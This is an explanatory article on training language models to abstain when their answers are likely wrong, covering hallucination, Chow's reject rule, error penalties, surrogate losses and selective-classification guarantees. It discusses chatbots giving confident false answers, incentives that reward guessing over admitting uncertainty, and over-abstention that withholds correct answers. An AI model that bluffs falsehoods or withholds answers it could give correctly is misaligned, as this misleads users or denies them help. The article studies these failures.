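# Training language models to abstain when their answers are likely wrong

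## What does it mean for a language model to abstain?

A language model is a program that produces text, and chatbots built on such models answer questions on almost any subject. Some of their answers are false but read as smoothly as the true ones, and researchers call these confident falsehoods hallucinations. One remedy is abstention, in which the model withholds an answer that would probably be wrong, for instance by returning "I don't know". The idea is older than language models. By 1970, engineers who built classifiers, programs that assign labels to inputs, were studying the effects of letting a classifier return no label for a doubtful input, a choice known as the reject option.

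A language model can respond to a factual question with a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, such as "I don't know". Much of the research on abstention concerns how to value an abstention relative to the other two outcomes. In November 2025, for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" The correct answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three chatbots gave wrong answers instead of abstaining: GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

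Some responses fall between answering and abstaining. GPT-5's reply began with the caution that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, then gave a false expansion. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats abstention as a spectrum and calls such mixtures of answer and disclaimer partial abstention. Measuring abstention therefore requires a decision about which responses count. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions that call for abstention, uses a second language model to label the responses. Its labels were right for 88% of a hand-checked sample, so small differences between abstention rates measured this way probably mean little.

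### Other reasons for not answering

Models can decline to answer for reasons unrelated to the risk of error. Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining into three categories: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous, since more than one film has that title. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" asks about an invented book. The third example is a request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door. The model could probably answer it accurately, but the reason to refuse is that the tutorial may help a burglar. Refusals of this kind belong to the study of safety and need different training data and tests.

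Questions without a definite answer are harder to distinguish from questions the model is likely to get wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues list six kinds: questions whose answer nobody has established, questions built on a false premise, questions about events after the model's training, matters of opinion, questions that lack necessary context, and questions whose intent is unclear. Their opening example is a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Neither a model nor a veterinarian could answer without knowing the dog's weight. The PGGB case is different, because a better-informed model would get it right. A workable test is whether a more knowledgeable answerer could settle the question. If so, the reason for abstaining is that this particular model is likely to be wrong. Questions about recent events fall between the two groups, because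 an answer exists but the model was trained before the events happened.

Researchers often ignore this distinction. Itai and colleagues classify the invented novel as a limit of the model's knowledge, although the novel has no author to know. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also builds its knowledge questions around things that are fictional, nonexistent or otherwise unsupported. A model could learn to spot made-up names and still guess about real but obscure ones, so good results on such questions are weak evidence about the PGGB kind.

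Some evidence suggests that the kinds of refusal are connected inside the model. Both groups computed the average difference in activations, the numbers a model computes at its intermediate layers, between questions that should draw a refusal and closely matched questions that should not. This difference defines a direction in the space of activations. Itai and colleagues found that adding the direction to a small model's activations made it abstain more and subtracting it made it abstain less. The direction for one ground for abstaining also affected abstention on the other grounds. Son and colleagues found that the overlap was uneven. A simple classifier trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's activations also separated unanswerable from answerable questions with 80–86% accuracy, but transfer from answerability to harmfulness reached only 58–63%, where chance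 is 50%. In training, models that learned safety refusals before knowledge refusals lost a good deal of general ability and factual accuracy, while the opposite order preserved both.

These results all come from models with at most nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. Still, they suggest that a developer who trains one kind of refusal should measure the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports them separately. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, and it abstained on factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5.

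### How a model is made, and where abstention can enter

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, uses an enormous amount of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that nothing in this process marks a sentence as true or false. Errors in spelling and grammar fade as models grow because both follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. If the model hasn't seen the birthday often enough to reproduce it, a plausible date is still the best continuation of the sentence.

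Kalai and colleagues turned this observation into a lower bound. In a simplified setting, if a pretrained model's probabilities fit its training text, the share of facts it gets wrong will be at least about as large as the share that appears exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. The bound holds even when the text contains no errors and many statements like "I don't know". Such a statement on a web page reflects what its writer didn't know, which differs from what the model doesn't know. Cleaner text with more admissions of ignorance would therefore not be enough to prevent these errors. Wen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found no research on teaching abstention during pretraining.

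The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of example conversations. This is the first natural place to teach abstention. The developer asks the model questions, checks its answers against a reference, replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know", and trains the model on the result. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), a question counts as known if the model answered it correctly before this training and as unknown otherwise, so the same question can count as known for one model and unknown for another. A variant called preference training uses pairs of responses with the better one marked, so that "I don't know" can rank above a false answer and below a true one.

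In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model generates responses to a question, a program or another model scores each of them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score given to "I don't know" therefore affects whether the model learns to abstain. If it is the same as the score for a wrong answer, a guess can score higher than abstaining but never lower.

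Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention after each training stage of Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after every stage. Fine-tuning and preference training mostly raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, but fine-tuning sharply lowered it for questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then lowered abstention. Most of the study's questions have no definite answer, so these results are indirect evidence about questions that have a definite answer but that the model would get wrong.

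A developer can also use selective answering, which leaves the model unchanged. The model answers every question, and a separate procedure scores how likely each answer is to be correct and withholds those with low scores. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) contrasts this with abstention training, in which the model itself learns when not to answer.

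### One hundred questions

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose we have a model's best answer to each of 100 questions and a stated probability that each answer is correct. The model abstains whenever this probability is below 50%.

| Stated probability | Questions | Best answer correct | Best answer wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 | answers |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 15 | answers |
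| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 | abstains |
| All | 100 | 64 | 36 | 80 answers, 20 abstentions |

**Coverage** is the share of questions that the model answers, here 80 of 100, or 80%. **Selective risk** is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 20 of 80, or 25%.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated, because 45 of the 50 answers it gave a probability of 90% were correct, as were 15 of the 30 at 50% and 4 of the 20 at 20%. Calibration alone does not make abstention possible. A model that gave all 100 answers a probability of 64% would also be calibrated, but its probabilities would not help anyone pick out the wrong ones.

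**Over-abstention** is the withholding of answers that would have been correct. The model would have answered 64 questions correctly but withheld four of those answers, or about 6%. Published figures often use a different measure. Wen and colleagues give a formula that divides the number of abstentions on questions labelled as answerable by the total number of such questions. If all 100 questions are labelled as answerable, the result is 20%, because the formula also counts the 16 abstentions that prevented an error. By that measure, answering "I don't know" in the PGGB case would have counted as over-abstention.

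If the model also abstains from the middle row, selective risk falls to 10%, but coverage falls to 50% and the model withholds 19 of its 64 correct answers. Abstaining less has the opposite effect. Anthropic observed this in Mythos 5.1, which abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

### Why one figure is not enough

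Zhang and colleagues compare two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 10,000 questions, the first gives 495 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, while the second gives 7,200 correct and 800 wrong. The first model ranks higher if we count wrong answers, and the second ranks higher if we count correct ones. Neither ranking shows which model is better at choosing which answers to withhold, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

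Any single score over all questions implicitly assigns a value to an abstention. Accuracy counts it as a wrong answer. The share of questions answered wrongly counts it as a correct one, and can therefore improve without any skill. If the model in the table withheld 20 answers at random, on average its errors would fall from 36 to about 29, but its selective risk would stay at 36%. When it instead abstains on 20 questions where its stated probability is low, the errors fall to 20. Only a comparison at equal coverage shows this difference.

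The term "hallucination rate" has more than one definition, which adds to the confusion. Zhang and colleagues define it as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, which is 20% in the table. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, defines it as the share of all responses other than correct answers, including abstentions, that are wrong answers, which is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Selective risk for the same behaviour is 25%.

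Real models differ in the same way as the imaginary ones. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, with 22% correct and 26% wrong. The older model was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors. Even so, gpt-5-thinking-mini had a selective risk of 54%, since 26 of every 48 answers it gave were wrong. Results from autumn 2026 show the same split among much stronger models. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%, while a third model, Gemini 4 Carbon, leads on correct answers minus incorrect ones.

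Ideally, the model should give every answer that would be correct and withhold every answer that would be wrong. For the table, this means giving the 64 correct answers and abstaining on the other 36 questions. In practice, training falls short in both directions, and *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists both excessive abstention and continued hallucination as failures. Some failure is unavoidable when a rule uses only the model's stated probability. The 15 correct and 15 wrong answers in the middle row have the same stated probability, so such a rule must keep all 30 or withhold all 30. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good of a correct one, and that comparison also determines the probability below which the model should abstain.

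## When is it better to abstain than to answer?

An early version of this problem arose in machines that read printed characters. Worn print and noise in the device made some characters hard to identify, and misreading one could do more harm than leaving it for a person to check. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the choice as a problem in statistical decision theory, assigning a loss to each outcome and looking for the rule with the lowest expected loss. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate are related under the best rule.

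### Chow's rule

Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong label and c for a rejection, where c is between 0 and 1. Suppose also that we know the probability of each possible label for every input. The expected penalty for giving a label is the probability that it is wrong, so the best label to give is the most likely one. If that label has probability p, its expected penalty is 1 − p. Rejecting is therefore better when 1 − p is greater than c, which means p is below 1 − c. If p equals 1 − c, the two options are equally good.

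Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss for each input also minimizes the overall expected loss, because the overall loss is an average over inputs and a decision about one input doesn't restrict the options for any other. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) applies the same argument to losses of any kind, which gives the rule of rejecting an input when the expected loss from predicting is at least c.

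With two classes, positive and negative, the rule abstains when the probability of the positive class falls in a band around 1/2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier returns "positive" if that probability is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and no label in between. The band narrows as c rises and disappears at c = 1/2. The more likely label always has a probability of at least 1/2, so guessing it has an average penalty of at most 1/2, and it makes no sense to abstain when the penalty for abstaining is higher than that.

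With K classes, the most likely label has a probability of at least 1/K, so rejection can be the better choice whenever c is below 1 − 1/K, which is 3/4 for four classes. Charoenphakdee and colleagues still keep c below 1/2 for any number of classes, because they want a classifier that never gives a label that is more likely to be wrong than right.

### From costs to points

An open question such as "What does PGGB stand for?" is like a classification problem with an enormous number of classes. Even the most likely answer may have a probability close to zero, so abstaining can be better than answering for almost any abstention penalty below 1.

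For questions, it is more convenient to use points, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the error penalty. An answer with probability p of being correct then scores p − λ(1 − p) on average. Answering is better than abstaining when this average is above 0, which happens when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This value is the confidence threshold t, which equals 1 − c in Chow's version.

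| Error penalty λ | Confidence threshold t | Equivalent rejection cost c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The penalty λ is the number of correct answers needed to offset one wrong answer. At λ = 9, nine correct answers offset one wrong one, so answering breaks even at a success rate of 90%. λ = 0 is binary grading, where a guess with a 1% chance of being correct is better than abstaining. Artificial Analysis' score, which subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, has λ = 1.

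In the middle row of the hundred-question example, the model had 30 answers, each with a 50% chance of being correct. At λ = 1, the 15 correct answers and the 15 wrong ones cancel out, so it doesn't matter whether the model answers. At λ = 3, answering would lose 30 points.

Whether to abstain also depends on the question's format. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has a probability of at least 1/2, so abstaining is never worthwhile if the error penalty is below 1. With four options, the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1/4, so abstaining is never worthwhile if the penalty is below 1/3.

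### One rule on three scales

Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all three, does not change whether answering or abstaining has the higher average score. Scoring schemes that look different can therefore make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a scheme might give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. If t = λ/(1 + λ), multiplying these scores by 1 − t gives (1 − t, 0, −t), and adding t to each then gives (1, t, 0). For λ = 3, the three equivalent scales are (1, 0, −3), (0.25, 0, −0.75) and (1, 0.75, 0).

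The scale with partial credit for abstaining has the same threshold, 0.75, as the scale with a penalty of three points, though it may look more lenient because a model that never answers gets 75% of the available points. The two scales also rank any set of models identically if all the models face the same questions. The threshold depends on where the score for abstaining lies between the scores for a wrong answer and a correct one. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) expresses this position as a ratio of costs: the cost of rejecting minus the cost of being correct, divided by the cost of being wrong minus the cost of being correct. This ratio is the largest probability of error worth accepting, and it is 0.25 on all three scales above.

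### A worked example

Suppose a model has answers to five questions, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 of being correct. The table gives the average score for answering each one.

| Probability correct | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
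| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| Answering everything | 2.85 | 0.7 | −3.6 | −16.5 |
| Following Chow's rule | 2.85 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

At λ = 3, the model should answer the top two questions and abstain on the rest, for an expected total of 1.0. Answering every question has an expected total of −3.6. Most of the loss comes from the question that the model has only a 0.1 probability of answering correctly. Answering it loses 2.6 points on average, though under binary grading it would gain 0.1.

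An expected total is an average, so the actual total can be lower. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, there is a 24% chance that at least one is wrong, and the model then scores less than the zero it would have got by abstaining on both. Chow's rule gives the best average over many questions, so a handful is too few to judge it by.

### Setting a target instead of a cost

It is often hard to quantify c or λ. A misdiagnosis harms a patient, while a rejection takes up a doctor's time, and the two have no common unit. One can instead set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk, or set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage. Chow's 1957 paper already included a version of the first approach, minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate.

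Both problems again lead to a threshold on p. Suppose that a model answers a question with p = 0.6 and abstains on one with p = 0.8. Answering the second question instead of the first would lower the risk without changing coverage, so the original policy wasn't optimal. The best policy therefore answers questions in descending order of p, and the target only determines where to stop. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves this in general for both targets. The result also covers a classifier that doesn't always return the most likely label, as long as p is the probability that the returned label is correct.

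The proof also covers cases where many inputs sit exactly at the threshold. In the hundred-question example, selective risk is 10% without the middle row and 25% with it, so if the permitted risk is 20%, the model can answer some of the middle questions but not all of them. Answering 16 of the 30, picked at random, gives an expected 13 errors in 66 answers. Under a fixed cost, ties at the threshold never matter, because answering and abstaining are equally good there.

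A permitted average risk of 20% can result in a threshold below 80%. In this example, the model gives some answers with only a 50% chance of being correct, because the safer answers bring the average risk down. Someone who wants every answer to be at least 80% reliable should therefore set a penalty instead of a permitted average risk.

With fixed penalties, t depends only on the scores. With a target for coverage or risk, the threshold depends on the whole mix of questions, so developers have to estimate it from data. If the questions become harder, a model with fixed coverage gives worse answers, while a model with fixed risk answers fewer questions.

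### How many errors does an abstention prevent?

In the hundred-question example, abstaining on the 20 least certain questions prevents 16 errors, or 0.8 per abstention. The next 30 abstentions prevent 15 errors, or 0.5 each, and the last 50 prevent 5, or 0.1 each. Abstaining has diminishing returns because the rule first removes the answers most likely to be wrong.

The general relation follows from formulas in Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. Let f(w) be the density of inputs whose most likely label has probability w. With two classes and a threshold t, the rejection rate R and the error rate E are

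R(t) = ∫ f(w) dw, from 1/2 to t

E(t) = ∫ (1 − w) f(w) dw, from t to 1.

Here E is the share of all inputs that receive a wrong label, so it is not the selective risk. Raising the threshold t by a small amount dt rejects a further share f(t) dt of the inputs. A fraction 1 − t of these would have received a wrong label, so E falls by (1 − t) f(t) dt. Dividing the change in E by the change in the rejection rate R gives dE/dR = −(1 − t).

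At the threshold, each further abstention prevents an average of 1 − t errors, which equals c = 1/(1 + λ). Abstaining is therefore worthwhile only while each further abstention prevents more than c errors on average. At λ = 3, c is 1/4, so the model in the example should abstain on 50 questions and answer the other 50.

Chow also showed that we can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone. If we know how many inputs the classifier rejects at every threshold, we know how many inputs there are at each level of p, and therefore how many errors to expect. The calculation requires no labels, provided that the probabilities are right.

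### When some errors are worse than others

So far every wrong answer has carried the same penalty. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) assigned a separate value to each kind of correct and wrong answer, and tested this approach on the medical records of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes. In several of the tests, correctly diagnosing diabetes earned 50 points, correctly finding a woman healthy earned 25, and abstaining lost 12.5.

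When a missed case lost 50 points, a false alarm 25 and a rejection 12.5, rejection was never worthwhile. If the probability of diabetes is known to be q, the label "diabetic" earns 75q − 25 on average and the label "healthy" earns 25 − 75q. One of these is always zero or more, so the better label always beats losing 12.5 points. Similarly, rejection is never worthwhile in Chow's version when its penalty is above 1/2.

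With penalties eight times as large, 400 and 200, the same calculation shows that rejection is the best choice for any q between about 0.09 and 0.75. This range isn't centred on 0.5 because missing a case is the worse mistake, so declaring a patient healthy takes much stronger evidence than declaring them diabetic. Tortorella chose the two thresholds from data, using a small neural network's scores, and got 0.10 and 0.90. With these thresholds, the classifier rejected 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones in a test set of fewer than 80 people.

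Penalties can also vary from one input to the next. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) write the rejection cost as c(x), which makes the threshold 1 − c(x) for input x. A chatbot might reasonably use λ = 1 for a film's release year and λ = 99 for a drug dose. It would then need to be 50% confident to answer the film question and 99% confident to answer the drug question.

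Some wrong answers are also closer to the truth than others, particularly when the answer is a number. Cheng and colleagues work out when a model should abstain if the loss is the square of the error. The best prediction is then the mean of the possible values, and the model should abstain when their variance exceeds the penalty for abstaining. For example, if the standard deviation of an estimated date is three years, the variance is 9, so the model should abstain when the penalty is less than 9.

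### When the probabilities are wrong

Everything above assumes that we know p, but in practice a model has only an estimate of it. An error in that estimate matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Some methods can therefore learn when to abstain without estimating p.

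An error in the model's estimate of p matters when it moves the estimate across the threshold t. The average score for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which equals (1 + λ)(p − t), so a wrong decision lowers the expected score by (1 + λ) times the distance between the true p and t. In the five-question example at λ = 3, suppose the model estimates p as 0.8 for the answer whose true p is 0.6. It will give that answer and lose 0.6 points on average, which cuts the expected total from 1.0 to 0.4. If it instead estimates p as 0.7 for the answer whose true p is 0.8, it will abstain and forgo only 0.2 points on average. Overconfidence can lower the expected score by up to λ points per question and underconfidence by at most 1, so overconfidence can do more damage when λ is above 1.

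Some errors in p are easy to correct. If a model overstates all its probabilities but still ranks its answers correctly, raising the threshold restores the best decisions. Franc and colleagues show that a score that preserves the ranking is enough to build the optimal rule.

Errors are harder to correct when they differ between groups of inputs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) illustrates this with two overlapping classes. Near the boundary, the probability estimates are too high for one class, so the classifier accepts inputs it should reject, and too low for the other, so it rejects inputs it should accept. Raising the threshold for both classes corrects the first mistake but makes the second worse. No single threshold gives the optimal decisions, but a higher threshold for the overestimated class and a lower one for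 the underestimated class can.

Fumera and colleagues tried this on images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using two classifiers that assigned each pixel to one of five kinds of land cover, such as carrots or bare soil. For the same share of rejected pixels, a separate threshold for each class gave higher accuracy than a single threshold. But they chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds set to the same value are equivalent to one, so on those pixels the best set of five can never do worse than the best single threshold. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the advantage would carry over to new images.

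A language model could have the same problem across subjects. For example, its medical answers might be correct 60% of the time when it states 90%, and its geography answers 85% of the time when it states 70%. At λ = 3 it should withhold the medical answers and give the geography ones, but any single threshold on its stated probabilities that allows the geography answers will also allow the medical ones. Separate thresholds would solve this, but the developer would need enough graded answers in each subject to set them.

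## How can a rule for abstaining be learned from data?

Chow's rule uses the probability that a label is correct. Developers don't know this probability, so they must learn a rule for abstaining from labelled examples. They can train an ordinary classifier, use one of its outputs as a confidence score, and reject inputs that score below a threshold. Alternatively, they can jointly train a predictor, which picks the label, and a rejector, which decides whether to return it. Thresholding is simpler, and developers can change the threshold after training. Joint training may do better when the confidence score is a poor guide to errors, or when the classifier should be trained differently because it can skip hard inputs.

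### Why training needs a substitute loss

Chow's penalties give the 0-1-c loss, which is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong one and c for a rejection. The parameters with the lowest average loss on the training examples are hard to find directly. Training procedures usually make small changes that lower the loss, but here a small change usually leaves every label and rejection as it was, so the average loss stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better. When a decision does flip, the loss jumps. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010) point out that this loss is not convex, which means roughly that its graph isn't shaped like a single bowl, and that minimising it directly easily becomes infeasible.

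A surrogate loss is an easier function that training minimises instead. It is useful if its minimum leads to the same decisions as the minimum of the original loss. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, constructed a convex one for two classes. Their classifier computes a score for each input and returns "positive" if the score is well above zero, "negative" if it is well below zero, and no label if it is close to zero. Let z be the score when the true label is positive and minus the score when it is negative, so that z is high when the classifier is confidently right. The surrogate loss is

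φ(z) = 1 − az for z < 0

φ(z) = 1 − z for 0 ≤ z < 1

φ(z) = 0 for z ≥ 1,

with a = (1 − c)/c. Since c = 1/(1 + λ), the slope a is just the error penalty λ.

The case c = 0.25, where a = 3, shows how this reproduces Chow's rule. If the label is positive with probability q, a score of 1 has an average loss of 4(1 − q), because its loss is 0 when the label is positive and 4 when it is negative. A score of 0 always has a loss of 1, and a score of −1 has an average loss of 4q. As the score varies, the average loss follows straight lines that meet at these three scores, so one of the three is always optimal. At q = 0.9, a score of 1 is best, with an average loss of 0.4. At q = 0.6, its average loss is 1.6, so a score of 0 is better and the classifier rejects. The switch comes at q = 0.75, which is Chow's threshold for c = 0.25. If a were 1, φ would be the ordinary hinge loss used to train support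 vector machines, and a score of 0 would never be better than both of the others.

A classifier trained on limited data won't produce scores of exactly −1, 0 and 1, so the developer still has to decide how close to zero counts as a rejection. Bartlett and Wegkamp's guarantee is strongest when the classifier rejects scores between −1/2 and 1/2. The 0-1-c loss then exceeds its minimum by at most 2c times the amount by which the surrogate loss exceeds its own minimum. For c = 0.25, a classifier within 0.1 of the minimum surrogate loss is within 0.05 of the minimum 0-1-c loss. Bartlett and Wegkamp also proved that learning can be faster when few inputs have probabilities near c or 1 − c. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) derives a related loss designed to estimate probabilities mainly near those two values.

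### Training a separate rejector

The equivalence with Chow's rule holds for the best of all possible score functions. But developers choose from a limited family, such as straight-line boundaries, and the best predictor in that family may give misleading scores. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 10. Labels are random below 2, negative between 2 and 6, and positive above 6. The best single cut-off is at 6, which gives the score x − 6. An input of 1 is far from the cut-off, so it looks like a safe negative even though its label is random. Any band around 6 wide enough to reject it would also reject every input from 1 to 10. A separate rejector can reject only the inputs below 2.

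Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, use an example of this kind to argue for learning the predictor h and the rejector r together. An input is rejected when r is zero or negative, and otherwise the sign of h determines the label. With the true label y written as 1 or −1, their main surrogate loss for c = 0.25 is

max(1 + (r − yh)/2, 0.25(1 − 2r), 0).

The first term is large when the rejector accepts an input that the predictor gets wrong. The second term grows as r falls, which discourages needless rejection. Minimising this loss over all possible pairs of functions also leads to Chow's decisions.

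Cortes and colleagues compared their method with Bartlett and Wegkamp's on seven public datasets. At c = 0.25, joint learning had the lower average loss on six of them, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the skin dataset, the loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043. To check that the gain didn't come simply from rejecting more inputs, they also adjusted the older method's threshold until both methods rejected the same share. The error rate among accepted inputs was then 13.5% for the older method and 3.0% for joint learning. The exception was the liver dataset, where joint learning rejected 98% of inputs and had a loss of 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 a classifier would get by rejecting everything. These results show that a separate rejector can help when the family of predictors is limited, but they leave open whether it would help a large neural network, whose outputs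 can follow much more complicated patterns.

### Avoiding probabilities altogether

The cost-sensitive method of Charoenphakdee and colleagues determines only whether some label's probability exceeds 1 − c, without estimating probabilities or using a separate rejector. For each class, it trains a classifier to predict "yes" or "no" for whether an input belongs to that class, with different penalties for the two kinds of mistake. If c = 0.2, a wrong "yes" has a penalty of 0.8 and a wrong "no" a penalty of 0.2, so "yes" has the lower expected penalty exactly when the probability of the class exceeds 0.8.

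If exactly one classifier outputs "yes", the method returns its class. Otherwise, it rejects the input. Perfect classifiers would never output more than one "yes", because two classes can't both have a probability above 0.8. Training still requires a surrogate loss, but any loss that leads to the right decisions in ordinary two-class classification will work, even if probabilities can't be recovered from it.

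That freedom helped most when the training data were unreliable. After the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, the version with the sigmoid loss beat the other methods in most tests. On tasks with several classes, the average loss of a standard network trained to estimate probabilities barely changed with the rejection cost. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, since the network failed to reject ambiguous inputs even after they rescaled its probabilities. But they applied the threshold that c implies, and a higher one might have worked better.

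### Answering only when error is impossible

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set aside the cost c and studied the trade-off between coverage and selective risk in classification with a reject option, which they call selective classification. They first asked whether a classifier could answer some inputs with no risk of error.

A classifier can learn when to abstain if the labels contain no noise and follow some rule in a known family. It keeps every rule in the family that fits all the training examples and answers only when those rules all agree. Suppose the labels switch from negative to positive at an unknown point on a line, and that the highest negative example is at 3 and the lowest positive one at 5. The switch must lie between them, so the classifier labels everything below 3 negative and everything above 5 positive, and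 abstains in between. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other method that guarantees zero errors has higher coverage.

If the family contains a finite number of rules, the share of rejected inputs shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. Infinite families have no such guarantee in general. With straight-line boundaries, for example, any error-free method must reject everything on some distributions of inputs, though the method does well on others.

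Real data are usually noisy, so there may be no rule that fits all the examples. Wiener and El-Yaniv's *Agnostic Selective Classification* therefore aims only to match the best rule in the family on the inputs that the classifier answers. The exact method requires too much computation to be practical, but an approximation consistently beat rejecting inputs based on their distance from the decision boundary.

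### A guarantee from held-out examples

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a trained network and make no assumptions about the rule behind the labels. Their method uses labelled examples held out from training to choose a threshold on a confidence score, and gives an upper bound on the selective risk.

The simplest case has a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the classifier accepts 300 of the held-out examples and gets all of them right. If its true selective risk were b, the probability of this would be (1 − b)^300. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

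b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

A classifier with a selective risk above 1% would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing this test, so we can say with 95% confidence that the risk is at most about 1%. The 95% is how often the procedure gives a valid bound over repeated samples. As a rule of thumb, the bound when there are no errors is 3 divided by the number of accepted examples, so 30 examples give a bound of about 10%. One error among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

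The calculation is invalid if the developer tries many thresholds and keeps one that showed no errors, because some thresholds will do well by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm searches for a threshold by repeated halving. This takes about log₂ m steps for m held-out examples, and the algorithm divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong bound equally among them. With 1,000 examples there are ten steps, so each gets 0.5%. If a threshold then accepts 300 examples without an error, the bound on the error rate is about 1.8%.

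They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that labelled 93.5% of them correctly. With the maximum risk set to 1% at 99.9% confidence, the method answered 79% of new test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The measured risk also stayed below the bound at each of the five looser targets.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, though a poor score mainly lowers coverage. But it requires the held-out examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier will receive in use. It also requires the classifier to stay the same, so a new version of the model needs a new test.

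The bound applies to the average over accepted inputs, so a change in the mix of inputs voids it. Suppose 90% of accepted inputs come from a group with a 0.5% error rate and 10% from a group with a 5.5% error rate. The selective risk is 1%. If the two groups later become equally common among accepted inputs, the risk rises to 3%, even though the classifier is unchanged. Error rates within a group can also rise. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) notes that differences between training data and the data seen in use often cause systematic errors.

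Even without any change, the second group has an error rate more than five times the guaranteed average. Abstaining can make such differences worse (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). A developer who needs a bound for each group has to test each group separately.

### The risk-coverage curve

A guarantee covers one threshold, while a risk-coverage curve shows how a classifier performs at all of them. To draw it, one ranks the classifier's answers from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time and plots the selective risk at each level of coverage. The curve depends on how the confidence scores rank the answers, not on the scores' values.

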